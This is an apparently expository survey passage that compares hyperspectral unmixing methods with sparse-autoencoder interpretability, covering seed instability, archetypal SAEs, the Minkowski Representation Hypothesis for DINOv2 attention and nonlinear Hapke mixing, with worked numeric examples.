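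Runs that share a starting decoder can also produce different results, because the encoder's starting weights and other parts of training are random. *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* measures this variation in autoencoders that take their input from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled images. The decoders start from the endmembers that SiVM finds. Repeated runs barely differed on Samson, but on Apex, another standard scene, runs that used a foundation model called Panopticon had an average squared abundance error of 0.418, relative to the squared size of the true abundances, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

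The benchmark's remedy is to train the autoencoder 15 times and average the endmembers and abundances. On Apex this reduced the error to 0.166 and its standard deviation to 0.01. The mean angle between the estimated and reference spectra fell from 17 to 10 degrees. More than 15 runs brought no further improvement.

Averaging 15 independent runs divides the random part of the squared error by 15, but no number of runs would remove an error they all share, such as the wrong road. The two Apex figures would then mean that a single run's error of 0.418 consists of about 0.27 from chance and 0.15 shared by all the runs. This split is rough because the benchmark measured only ten single runs. With another foundation model, DOFA, averaging lowered the Apex error only from 0.219 to 0.212.

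The averages also make sense only if each column represents the same material in every run. Suppose two runs both recover the toy image's spectra perfectly, but the second lists B and C in the opposite order. Averaging column by column gives A correctly but replaces both B and C with (0.4, 0.35), the half-and-half mixture Q. The averaged abundances for pixel P are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which rebuild it as (0.25, 0.475) instead of (0.24, 0.46). The reconstruction looks acceptable although two of the three endmembers are wrong. The benchmark's averaging formula doesn't match columns across runs, though the shared SiVM initialization probably keeps them in order.

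### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAEs usually start from random weights, so comparing two of them requires matching their latents first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on activations from Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

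They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the share was 30%.

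The cutoff is loose by unmixing standards. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so EndNet's wrong road spectrum would have counted as a match for the true one. But 0.7 is far above chance for an SAE, because random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, whereas reflectance spectra all point in broadly similar directions.

The share of latents without a match fell only slowly with more runs. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that continues to zero. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it.

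Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent fires. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865 out of 1, even though its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that make sense to people.

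Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report better agreement. They match the atoms of two dictionaries and average the cosine similarity of the pairs, which reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations with suitable design choices. That average can hide a large minority of mismatches, since it would also be 0.80 if 75% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest only 0.35. But they also found that atoms which agree more closely tend to have explanations with more similar meanings, so the measure seems to capture something about content.

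Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that the two studies contradict each other on one point: Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than those with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Different numbers of dead latents, which never fire, may explain part of the disagreement. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents shared between runs on the language model GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty.

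Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function's many local minima, and conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations rather than listing the network's true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting an SAE's features as one approximate decomposition, since others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

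### Archetypal analysis

One proposed cure for this instability came from a method that remote sensing had already used for unmixing. In 1994 the statisticians Cutler and Breiman introduced archetypal analysis, which describes every data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, and every archetype as a weighted average of data points. For an image X with one pixel per column, this means

X ≈ X B H

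where the endmembers are the columns of X B, and H holds the abundances. The entries of B and H are nonnegative, and each of their columns adds up to 1. If a column of B has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, the endmember is simply one pixel, as in VCA. If the weight is spread over several nearly pure pixels, the endmember is their average, which reduces noise. The analyst can also trace every endmember back to particular places in the image.

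Zouaoui, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2022), in *Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, fit this model by updating B and H in turn. Each update has the form

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × gradient) ÷ total

where η is the step size. If three abundances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the exponents are 0, 0.5 and −0.5, the new abundances are about 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. They stay positive and add up to 1 without a separate correction, which makes the method fast on graphics processors. H starts with equal abundances everywhere, and B starts almost uniform, with small random differences. Without those differences, all the endmembers would start identical and remain so.

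The problem is non-convex, like SAE training, so the choice of algorithm affects which solution it reaches. Because one run is quick, Zouaoui and colleagues train an ensemble and add a model selection procedure, which makes the results less sensitive to the settings. They report better results than matrix factorisation and recent neural networks on six real scenes.

They also say that the method doesn't need pure pixels. It will run without them, but each endmember is an average of pixels, and an average of mixed pixels is still a mixture. The endmembers therefore can't lie outside the convex hull of the data. With the six toy pixels mixed 80:20, for example, the largest triangle the method could return is the one N-FINDR finds, which has about half the true area. Some earlier unmixing methods relaxed the constraint for this reason and let endmembers lie slightly outside the hull.

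### The archetypal SAE

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, applied the same rule to the atoms of an SAE. They had found that TopK SAEs trained on image networks disagreed badly between runs, and reasoned that atoms free to point anywhere could end up in directions that have little to do with the data. In an archetypal SAE, the dictionary is

D = W A

where A holds the activations, one per row, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Every atom is then a weighted average of real activations. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay as they were, so the constraint works with TopK or JumpReLU.

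With hundreds of millions of activations, W would be far too large. For 3,840 atoms and 250 million activations it would have almost a trillion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and use only the cluster averages, or centroids, which they collect in a matrix C. This cuts W to about 123 million entries. But centroids lie well inside the cloud of activations, so their hull is smaller than the hull of the data. The relaxed version makes up for this by letting each atom move a short distance away:

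D = W C + Λ

Here δ limits the length of each row of Λ. Training adjusts W and Λ and leaves C fixed.

Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on the image network DINOv2, running each method four times. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched atoms.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Highest cosine between two atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.728 |
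| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.973 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.999 |

The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of older methods with the accuracy of an SAE. But its atoms were more alike, with the closest pair about 13 degrees apart, compared with 43 degrees for the TopK SAE. Near-duplicates make it harder to tell which atom is active, and similar spectra in a spectral library cause the same problem.

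In another test, each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the dictionary had one atom per object in the set. For each object, Fel and colleagues looked for a latent whose activation showed whether the object was in the image. On DINOv2, the best latents were right 94% of the time for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. Always guessing "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. The archetypal result is impressive, but a dictionary of 20 atoms in hundreds of dimensions is far from overcomplete, so the task is closer to unmixing a scene with 20 materials than to resolving superposition.

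### Removing the shared start

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability score is weak evidence about the effect of the archetypal constraint, because all the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary. K-means gives the same centroids when the data and seed are the same, and W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom starts as one of those centroids. The encoder's weights and the order of the data did vary between runs. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries.

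Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start, without any archetypal constraint, to separate the two effects. They used activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160M and DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, the latter following Fel and colleagues' published example code. Distance is 1 minus the average cosine between matched atoms, so lower values mean more agreement. R² is the share of variance the SAE reconstructs.

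| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable on both networks, and it reconstructed the activations better than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also removed the constraint from the archetypal SAE and got the same figures as in the last row. Removing the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into the ordinary one with the shared start, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

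A second experiment tested whether the constraint makes SAEs with different initializations converge. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens and tracked the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. With random weights in W, the archetypal pair started about 0.88 apart, roughly the distance between two sets of unrelated random directions, and ended at about 0.35. The ordinary TopK pair, also started randomly, ended at about 0.17. With the usual k-means start, the archetypal pair stayed at zero throughout. The randomly started runs therefore still converged under the constraint, but more slowly than without it.

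Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" to mean agreement at the end of training and "stabilisation" to mean convergence from different starts. Stabilisation is better evidence about the data, because a shared start can produce agreement by itself. For example, 20 EndNet runs that started from VCA endmembers settled on nearly the same error for road. Unmixing researchers routinely start from extracted endmembers, but they usually judge the result against reference spectra, which interpretability researchers don't have.

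A second problem with the stability score is that cosines measure angles from the origin, and a network's activations often lie to one side of it. Two atoms at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. Centring reduced the average cosine among the k-means centroids from 0.298 to about zero on DINOv2, and from 0.362 to about zero on Pythia-160M. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code. Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in both of their own experiments.

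Centring probably accounts for only a small part of the original result. If a common direction made up 30% of every atom's squared length, removing it would lower a stability score of 0.927 to about 0.90. That is still far above 0.542, so the shared start is a much more likely explanation for the difference.

Centring also changes what the archetypal constraint does. Reflectance spectra lie on one side of the origin, so their hull rules out most directions. Centred activations surround the origin, like the pentagon's five directions, and so do their centroids. An atom can then point in any direction and stay inside the hull if it is short enough, so the constraint limits the atoms' lengths but not their directions. The encoder can make up for a short atom with a larger coefficient, because an SAE has no sum-to-one constraint. The lower R² of the archetypal SAE probably comes from how the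 constraint affects training, since the directions it needs are still available.

The ablation has limits, most of which Brzozowski and Chung state themselves. They used only the example code's settings, and longer training might change the order of the methods. The vision test covers one class of images, and the language test covers one layer of one small model. The random-start experiment differed from the main comparison in text, training length and distance, so the two sets of Pythia figures can't be combined. Brzozowski and Chung have also proposed their own stabilising method. They leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other advantages, and their experiments don't address the collage test, which measures accuracy instead of agreement.

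Brzozowski and Chung kept the centroids fixed even when the weights in W were random. A stricter test of the whole procedure would compute new centroids for each run from a different sample of activations. If k-means produced similar centroids from every sample, the shared start would at least reflect the data; otherwise, the original agreement would depend on one particular clustering.

### Averaging thousands of atoms

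The 15-run average from unmixing suggests a simpler response to unstable SAEs, which is to train several and combine them. Combining runs requires matching their components. Five endmembers have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. For 32,768 latents, the Hungarian algorithm can find the match, and Paulo and Belrose ran it on all 36 pairs of their nine SAEs. Matching is therefore practical, but training SAEs takes much more computation than training unmixing models. Fifteen runs on the Apex scene took less than half an hour in total, while each of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs processed 8 billion tokens.

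Averaging should work well for latents that appear in every run with small random errors. Suppose the atoms for one feature have a cosine of 0.7 with each other because each is the true direction plus independent noise. Each atom is then about 33 degrees from the true direction, and the average of nine is about 12 degrees from it.

Averaging is a problem for latents that have no real counterpart. The latent for country names in court citations had a cosine of 0.10 with its partner, which responded to a few characters inside longer words. Their average would point about 42 degrees away from each and would probably represent neither. A similar problem arises when one run has a single latent for French and another has separate latents for legal and ordinary French. Averaging the general latent with one of the specific ones mixes two levels of detail, and more runs would not make the result more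 accurate.

In unmixing, the analyst fixes the number of endmembers and a good initialization gives each one a place in the list, so runs disagree mostly about the exact spectra. SAE runs also disagree about which features to include. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and 35% of the latents in each occur in none of the others. These add up to about 103,000 latents, more than three times the size of a single dictionary.

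One alternative is to average only the latents that recur. This would give a shorter, more reliable list, but it would discard interpretable latents that only one run found, and it would make the reconstruction worse. The averaged atoms would also need a new encoder or a solver like SUnSAL, because the old encoders were trained with the old dictionaries. Recurrence counts as evidence only if the runs start independently. A shared start would make matching easier, but it would also make atoms recur whether or not the data support them.

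Another option is to average the reconstructions instead of the dictionaries. This usually reduces the error for the same reason as in unmixing, but it leaves the analyst with several lists of features instead of one. Averaging dictionaries looks more useful for a small group of features, such as those for a few languages, where the analyst can check every match by reading the text that activates the latents.

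## Image tokens as sums of convex mixtures in DINOv2

Feature strengths in a network have no fixed total, so most of the geometry of unmixing does not apply to them. Attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens, is an exception because its weights always add up to 1. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposing that each activation in the image network DINOv2 is a sum of several mixtures, each resembling a mixed pixel.

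### Attention as mixing

DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabeled images, divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. It represents each patch by a token, which is a vector of 768 numbers in DINOv2-B, the version that Fel and colleagues studied. It also uses five tokens that don't correspond to any patch, for a total of 261.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every token. To update one token, it compares that token's query with all 261 keys, which gives a score s_j for each token j. It then turns the scores into weights and averages the values:

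α_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_261))

output = α_1 v_1 + … + α_261 v_261

The first formula is the same softmax that some unmixing autoencoders use to compute abundances. Its weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of the values. If there were only three tokens and their values were the toy spectra A, B and C, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce the toy pixel P.

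Each layer of DINOv2-B has 12 attention heads, whose value vectors have 64 numbers each. The layer uses a matrix to convert each head's output into 768 numbers, then adds the 12 results. The sum is like the spectrum a spectrometer would record if it combined light from 12 scenes, each with its own materials and proportions.

### A dictionary of 32,000 atoms

Fel and colleagues began with the usual assumption that features are sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. They trained an archetypal SAE, whose atoms are weighted averages of real activations, on 1.4 million images. It had 32,000 atoms, built from 128,000 k-means centroids, with 8 active per token, and it explained more than 88% of the variance. Several observations fitted the assumption badly:

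- More pairs of atoms were strongly aligned than among random directions. The team also computed a nearly ideal arrangement of 32,000 directions, in which no two had a cosine above 0.066, and the dictionary was further from this ideal than random directions are.
- The atoms were concentrated in relatively few dimensions, especially those that mattered for one task, such as estimating depth.
- Some atoms pointed in almost exactly opposite directions and responded to opposite properties, such as white and black shirts.
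- Three atoms were active across the whole dataset. They encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.
- The tokens of a single image formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the team removed the information about position.

Of these findings, the alignment between atoms depends most on the choice of an archetypal SAE. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the closest atoms of the relaxed archetypal SAE were much more alike than those of an ordinary SAE. Some of the alignment could also have been present before training. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes the dictionary as randomly initialised, but the published code for archetypal SAEs starts from k-means centroids, which Brzozowski and Chung found to be partly aligned without centring.

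The opposite pairs are unlikely to be an artefact of constraining atoms to the convex hull of the data, since two opposite atoms can both lie in the hull only if it contains the origin. But the pairs are weak evidence against the view that features are directions, because an SAE with nonnegative coefficients needs two atoms to represent a single property that can vary both ways.

The findings about position and smoothness have the firmest support, because the team confirmed them without the SAE. Up to layer 8, linear classifiers could recover a patch's exact position from its token. By the last layers, the positional information had shrunk to about two dimensions, roughly a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

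### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis describes activations in terms of archetypes, which are fixed points in activation space. There are many more archetypes than dimensions, and they fall into m separate groups, or tiles. The convex hull of tile i is a polytope P_i, a shape with flat sides. The hypothesis has two conditions:

1. The activation space is the Minkowski sum P_1 ⊕ P_2 ⊕ … ⊕ P_m, which is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each polytope.
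2. Each activation is a sum of contributions from a few active tiles, far fewer than m. Each contribution is a weighted average of that tile's archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

In Fel and colleagues' example, a token on a rabbit might add together a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. Each mixture follows the linear mixing model, but only their sum appears in the activation.

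Suppose one tile is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and another is a line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Sliding the triangle along the segment sweeps out their Minkowski sum, a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 2). Each corner is the sum of a corner of the triangle and an end of the segment; for example, (3, 1) is (2, 0) plus (1, 1).

An algorithm like VCA would therefore return combinations such as "rabbit, on the left, nearby" instead of "rabbit" when applied to such a sum. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three tiles with six archetypes each have 18 archetypes in total, but their sum can have up to 216 corners, one for each combination. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) gives the same count for three heads attending over six tokens, although its polytopes are built from keys instead of values.

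The two conditions are not fully consistent, because a sum over all m polytopes includes points to which every tile contributes, while the second condition allows only a few tiles to contribute. Fel and colleagues add that different tiles may be active for different inputs, which would make the space a union of smaller sums. Attention doesn't explain how a tile could become inactive, because each head's weights add up to 1 for every token.

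### From one image to fixed archetypes

Fel and colleagues prove that the output of an attention layer always lies in the Minkowski sum of its heads' polytopes. This is true of any transformer with softmax attention, including one whose features are sparse directions, so it doesn't favour either hypothesis. The corners of those polytopes are the values of the tokens in a particular image, so they change from one image to the next. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay fixed across images, and the proof doesn't provide them.

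Even within one image, a head's polytope isn't a simplex, because it is the convex hull of 261 value vectors in 64 dimensions, where a simplex can have at most 65 corners. Many sets of attention weights can therefore give the same output, as happens in unmixing when a spectral library has more spectra than the sensor has bands.

In a stronger version of the theorem, the outputs can fill the whole sum if each head can produce any pattern of scores. DINOv2-B doesn't meet this condition for a full image, where the scores would have to vary in 261 independent ways. Its queries have 64 numbers, so the scores can vary in at most 64 independent ways, or 65 if we count adding a constant to all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged.

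Between attention layers, MLP layers add vectors that aren't weighted averages. A normalisation step also rescales each token by a factor that depends on the token, much as uneven lighting rescales pixels. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this step preserves the mixtures exactly only if the factor is held fixed.

Because of attention, a feature can also be active in one part of an image but caused by another. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" atoms. One, for example, responds to patches without a rabbit, but only if there is a rabbit somewhere else in the image. When the team masked random parts of the image, masking the rabbit had the largest effect on the atom. A map of this atom would therefore highlight patches without the rabbit, unlike an abundance map, which shows where a material is.

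### Three tests on DINOv2

The paper reports three tests on tokens from the last layer, and describes the results as preliminary.

Fel and colleagues moved in a straight line from one token to another and measured the distance to the nearest real token. The line quickly moved away from the real tokens, while a path that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to them, as it must by construction. They take this as support for the hypothesis, arguing that movements within several polytopes add up to a path that looks curved. But a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result would fit better if different tokens used different tiles. It could also mean only that the tokens are sparse, since a point inside the shape can still be far from every sampled token.

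Another test used archetypal analysis, which models each token as one convex mixture, the single-tile case of the hypothesis. With 10 archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens with less error than the SAE. This treats each image as a small hyperspectral scene with 10 endmembers, and the linear mixing model seems to fit it well. However, the archetypes are fitted to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, and a nine-component principal component analysis, which has no convexity constraint, would fit at least as well. The result is therefore good evidence that an image's tokens lie in few dimensions, but weak evidence that they form a polytope. It also doesn't test whether tokens are sums of several tiles.

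When the team clustered the archetypes by how often they were active together, the archetypes formed blocks, as the hypothesis predicts for tiles. Clustering can produce some block structure by itself, so this result should be compared with a random baseline. The team did compare the SAE's atoms with random and shuffled baselines, and found little evidence of blocks among the atoms.

### Recovering the parts from the sum

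Knowing the tiles isn't always enough to recover the weights. In the pentagon, the point (1, 1) could be (0, 0) from the triangle plus (1, 1) from the segment. It could also be (1, 1) from the triangle, halfway along its longest side, plus (0, 0) from the segment.

The tiles themselves are also ambiguous. Fel and colleagues give the example of a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. Cutting the horizontal segment in two at any point gives another valid list of parts. A preference for fewer parts would settle that case, but a regular hexagon is harder. It is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles that point in opposite directions, and both descriptions use six archetypes. Shifting one tile and moving another by the opposite amount also leaves every sum unchanged, so the sums don't determine the archetypes' exact positions.

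They conclude that the activations of one layer generally don't determine the parts without strong additional assumptions. Their general proof describes a shape by how far it extends in each direction. These distances add up when shapes do, and the proof assumes that any way of dividing them corresponds to real shapes, which isn't always true. A triangle, for example, can be split only into a sum of smaller triangles with the same proportions, and the same holds for every simplex. Many sums can be split in more than one way, but a single scene under the linear mixing model is an exception because it forms a simplex.

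Sums of simplices can also be separated if each simplex has its own dimensions. If the segment in the example pointed straight up from the triangle's plane, the sum would be a prism. A point's horizontal coordinates would then give its weights in the triangle, and its height would give its position on the segment.

Small transformers can learn such an arrangement. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained them on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. The network received a single token for each combination of the five outputs, and nothing indicated that there were five processes. To predict well, it had to keep track of each process's hidden state. For three of the processes, this means tracking three probabilities that add up to 1, whose possible values form a triangle.

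Tracking all the combinations jointly would take 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes only 10. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, and each process had its own perpendicular subspace. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this result to interacting agents. But the main network of Shai and colleagues had 120 dimensions, which left plenty of room to represent the processes without superposition.

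*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) later tested recovery with few parts active at a time. It keeps the sum but allows each part to be any low-dimensional shape, not just a convex mixture. On artificial data with known parts, SAEs that activate atoms in groups recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each part, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The data followed the model exactly, but the experiment suggests that the parts can be recovered from their sum if they have few dimensions and few are active.

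### Access to the separate heads

A spectrometer records only the total light, but a researcher can record every attention head's output, values and weights while the network runs. Fel and colleagues suggest using these recordings to resolve the ambiguity.

For one attention layer of DINOv2-B, separating the heads from their summed output is easy. The 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, 768 in total, and a 768-by-768 matrix turns them into the output. If that matrix is invertible, its inverse recovers what each head produced. The activation at the end of the network is harder to separate because it is a running total over 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP.

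*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) writes the final image vector of CLIP, a model that links images with text, as the sum of the initial embedding and the contributions of 24 MLPs and 384 attention heads. Each head's contribution splits further into one term for each of 257 tokens, so attention alone provides almost 99,000 terms. In remote sensing, this would be like receiving a separate spectrum for every patch of ground inside a pixel, already multiplied by that patch's area.

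The attention weights also show directly which outputs are pure. If one token's score is 10 higher than all 260 others, the others together receive about 1.2% of the weight, and the head's output is almost exactly that token's value vector. VCA, by contrast, uses the shape of the data to estimate which pixels are pure.

But a value may combine several features, because it is computed from a token that may already contain many. Separating the heads therefore leaves a smaller unmixing problem inside each one. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a separate sparse encoder for each head, and a shared decoder combines their latents to predict the layer's output. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) instead describes each head's output with a fixed dictionary, using a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that selects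 atoms for a whole dataset at once. This method is close to sparse unmixing with a library and a collaborative penalty.

Both approaches assume that heads are useful units. The tiles in the rabbit example are categories that people find natural, such as animals and positions, and a network could spread one category over several heads or combine several in one head. Fel and colleagues don't claim to have matched tiles to heads, and they list a block structure for each head as a prediction for future work.

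### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to test the full hypothesis on a language model. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) comes closest, by looking for individual simplices in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Levinson grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder by the subspaces they span, then used a neural version of archetypal analysis to fit a simplex to each group's contribution to the activation. This produced 13 candidates, 11 of them triangles. The corners of one candidate seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person.

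Several latents can look like a simplex without forming a mixture if each covers a different kind of context. Levinson therefore checked whether position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. With only three random groups, all of them would fail about 30% of the time even if real and random groups were equally likely to pass. A position in a triangle also contains two independent numbers, while a latent provides one, so a comparison with all the latents in the group would be fairer.

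The hypothesis also implies a limit on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Moving an activation towards an archetype should have a growing effect only until the activation reaches it, because a weight, like an abundance, can't exceed 1. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why strong steering often stops working, although any push far outside the normal range of activations might have the same result. Levinson steered towards the corners of his simplices, but most of the real candidates did no better than the random groups. The best scored 0.419, against 0.358 for the best random group.

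Other work supports describing activations by region more than as sums. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation, and finds that many of the regions have a coherent meaning. Its method describes an activation by the region it falls in and doesn't add up contributions from several tiles.

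Convex regions are also compatible with ordinary SAEs, so finding one in a network's activations wouldn't rule out a description in terms of directions. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so several latents together can enclose a region. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that some finite set of such latents can isolate a concept if and only if no other data lie in, or come arbitrarily close to, the concept's convex hull.

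## Nonlinear mixing of light and nonlinear features

All the methods so far assume that contributions add up. *Nonlinear Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images* (Dobigeon, Tourneret and colleagues, 2013) gives two conditions for light to mix linearly: the materials must lie in patches much larger than the path of the light between them, and each ray must touch only one material before it reaches the sensor. A forest breaks the second condition, because light bounces between leaves and soil. Sand and mineral powders break both, because light passes among many grains before it escapes.

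### Light that bounces twice

If one surface reflects 40% of the light and a second reflects 50% of what reaches it, 20% survives both bounces. Bilinear models therefore add products of spectra to the linear mixing model:

y = M a + Σ β_ij (m_i ⊙ m_j) + w

The sum runs over all pairs of materials, ⊙ multiplies two spectra band by band, and β_ij is the strength of the interaction.

Suppose two materials have spectra (0.4, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2). Their interaction term is (0.20, 0.16). If each covers half the pixel and β is 0.25, the sensor measures (0.45, 0.50) + (0.05, 0.04) = (0.50, 0.54). Linear least squares with the sum-to-one constraint gives about 55% and 45% instead of 50% each. Without the constraint, abundances of 0.53 and 0.58 fit the pixel exactly, though they add up to 1.11. A blind method that allows a third endmember might return (0.20, 0.16) as a material, darker than the other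 two because light loses energy at every bounce.

The models differ in how they set β. In Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias's model, β varies freely and counts towards the total of 1, which makes each product what Dobigeon and colleagues call a "virtual endmember". Six materials then become 21 components, which a linear solver can handle because EMIT has 285 bands. The Fan model sets β to the product of the two abundances, as in the example, and the generalised bilinear model multiplies that product by a factor between 0 and 1. In both, a material that is absent from a pixel can't interact with anything. In simulations, the pure spectra also stayed at the corners of the data, so N-FINDR may still work when the interactions are weak.

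### Hapke's conversion

In a powder, light may meet dozens of grains, and products of two spectra are no longer enough. The physicist Bruce Hapke's model starts from the single-scattering albedo, the fraction of light that survives an encounter with one grain. Light meets each kind of grain in proportion to its share of the total cross-section, so the average albedo is a weighted average, just as reflectance is in a checkerboard. The nonlinearity comes afterwards, when many encounters combine to produce the reflectance. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Physics-Based and Data-Driven Models for Hyperspectral Image Unmixing*, give a simplified formula for spherical grains that scatter light equally in all directions:

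r = ω / [(1 + 2c₁√(1 − ω)) (1 + 2c₂√(1 − ω))]

Here r is the reflectance in one band, ω is the average albedo, and c₁ and c₂ are the cosines of the angles at which the light arrives and leaves.

Suppose both angles are zero, and a powder is half dark grains with an albedo of 0.36 and half bright grains with an albedo of 0.99. The pure powders have reflectances of 0.053 and 0.688. The mixture's albedo is 0.675, which gives a reflectance of 0.147, far below the midpoint of 0.370. A linear method would therefore estimate that only 15% of the grains are bright. Light in the mixture soon hits a dark grain, so the dark grains lower the reflectance far more than their share of the mixture suggests.

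The formula is one-to-one, so an analyst can invert it. A reflectance of 0.147 becomes an albedo of 0.675, halfway between 0.36 and 0.99, and linear unmixing then gives the right answer. The result is a share of cross-section, and converting it to a share of mass requires the grains' size and density.

Linear unmixing remains common partly because the full model needs more information about the grains and the viewing geometry than most analysts have. *Hyperspectral Unmixing using Iterative, Sparse and Ensambling Approaches for Large Spectral Libraries* (2025) gives as another reason that linear estimates vary less and are easier to interpret.

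### Mixtures with known proportions

Laboratory mixtures can show whether modeling the physics helps. *Spectral Mixture Modeling with Laboratory Near-Infrared Data I* (Emran, 2025) used spectra of water ice mixed with frozen sulfuric acid hydrate, two materials found on Jupiter's moon Europa. The grains were all about 100 micrometres across, and the spectrum of each pure material was known.

| True share of acid hydrate | Linear estimate | Hapke estimate | Linear spectral error | Hapke spectral error |
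|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 11% | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 25% | 40% | 28% | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 80% | 86% | 82% | 0.011 | 0.012 |

Hapke's model gave more accurate abundance estimates for all three mixtures, but the linear model fitted the spectrum slightly better for two of them. An analyst who chose between the models by reconstruction error would have picked the less accurate one for those two mixtures.

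Zhao, Chen and He (2019), in *A laboratory-created dataset with ground-truth for hyperspectral unmixing evaluation*, built scenes for several kinds of mixing. For linear mixing, they printed checkerboards in magenta, yellow and cyan, with squares about 0.2 millimetres wide, and photographed them at 0.86 millimetres per pixel. The linear method's abundance errors averaged 0.03 over ten patterns. They also mixed quartz sands of four colours, with grains about 0.3 millimetres across. Over 14 uniform mixtures, the linear method's error averaged 0.163, compared with 0.094 for Hapke's model. K-Hype, which adds a flexible nonlinear function to the linear model, averaged 0.122. Two other nonlinear models averaged about 0.18, worse than the linear method.

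White sand shows the same bias as the powder example. In the mixture with 25% of each colour, the linear method estimated only 2.5% white, while K-Hype estimated 22% and Hapke's model 33%.

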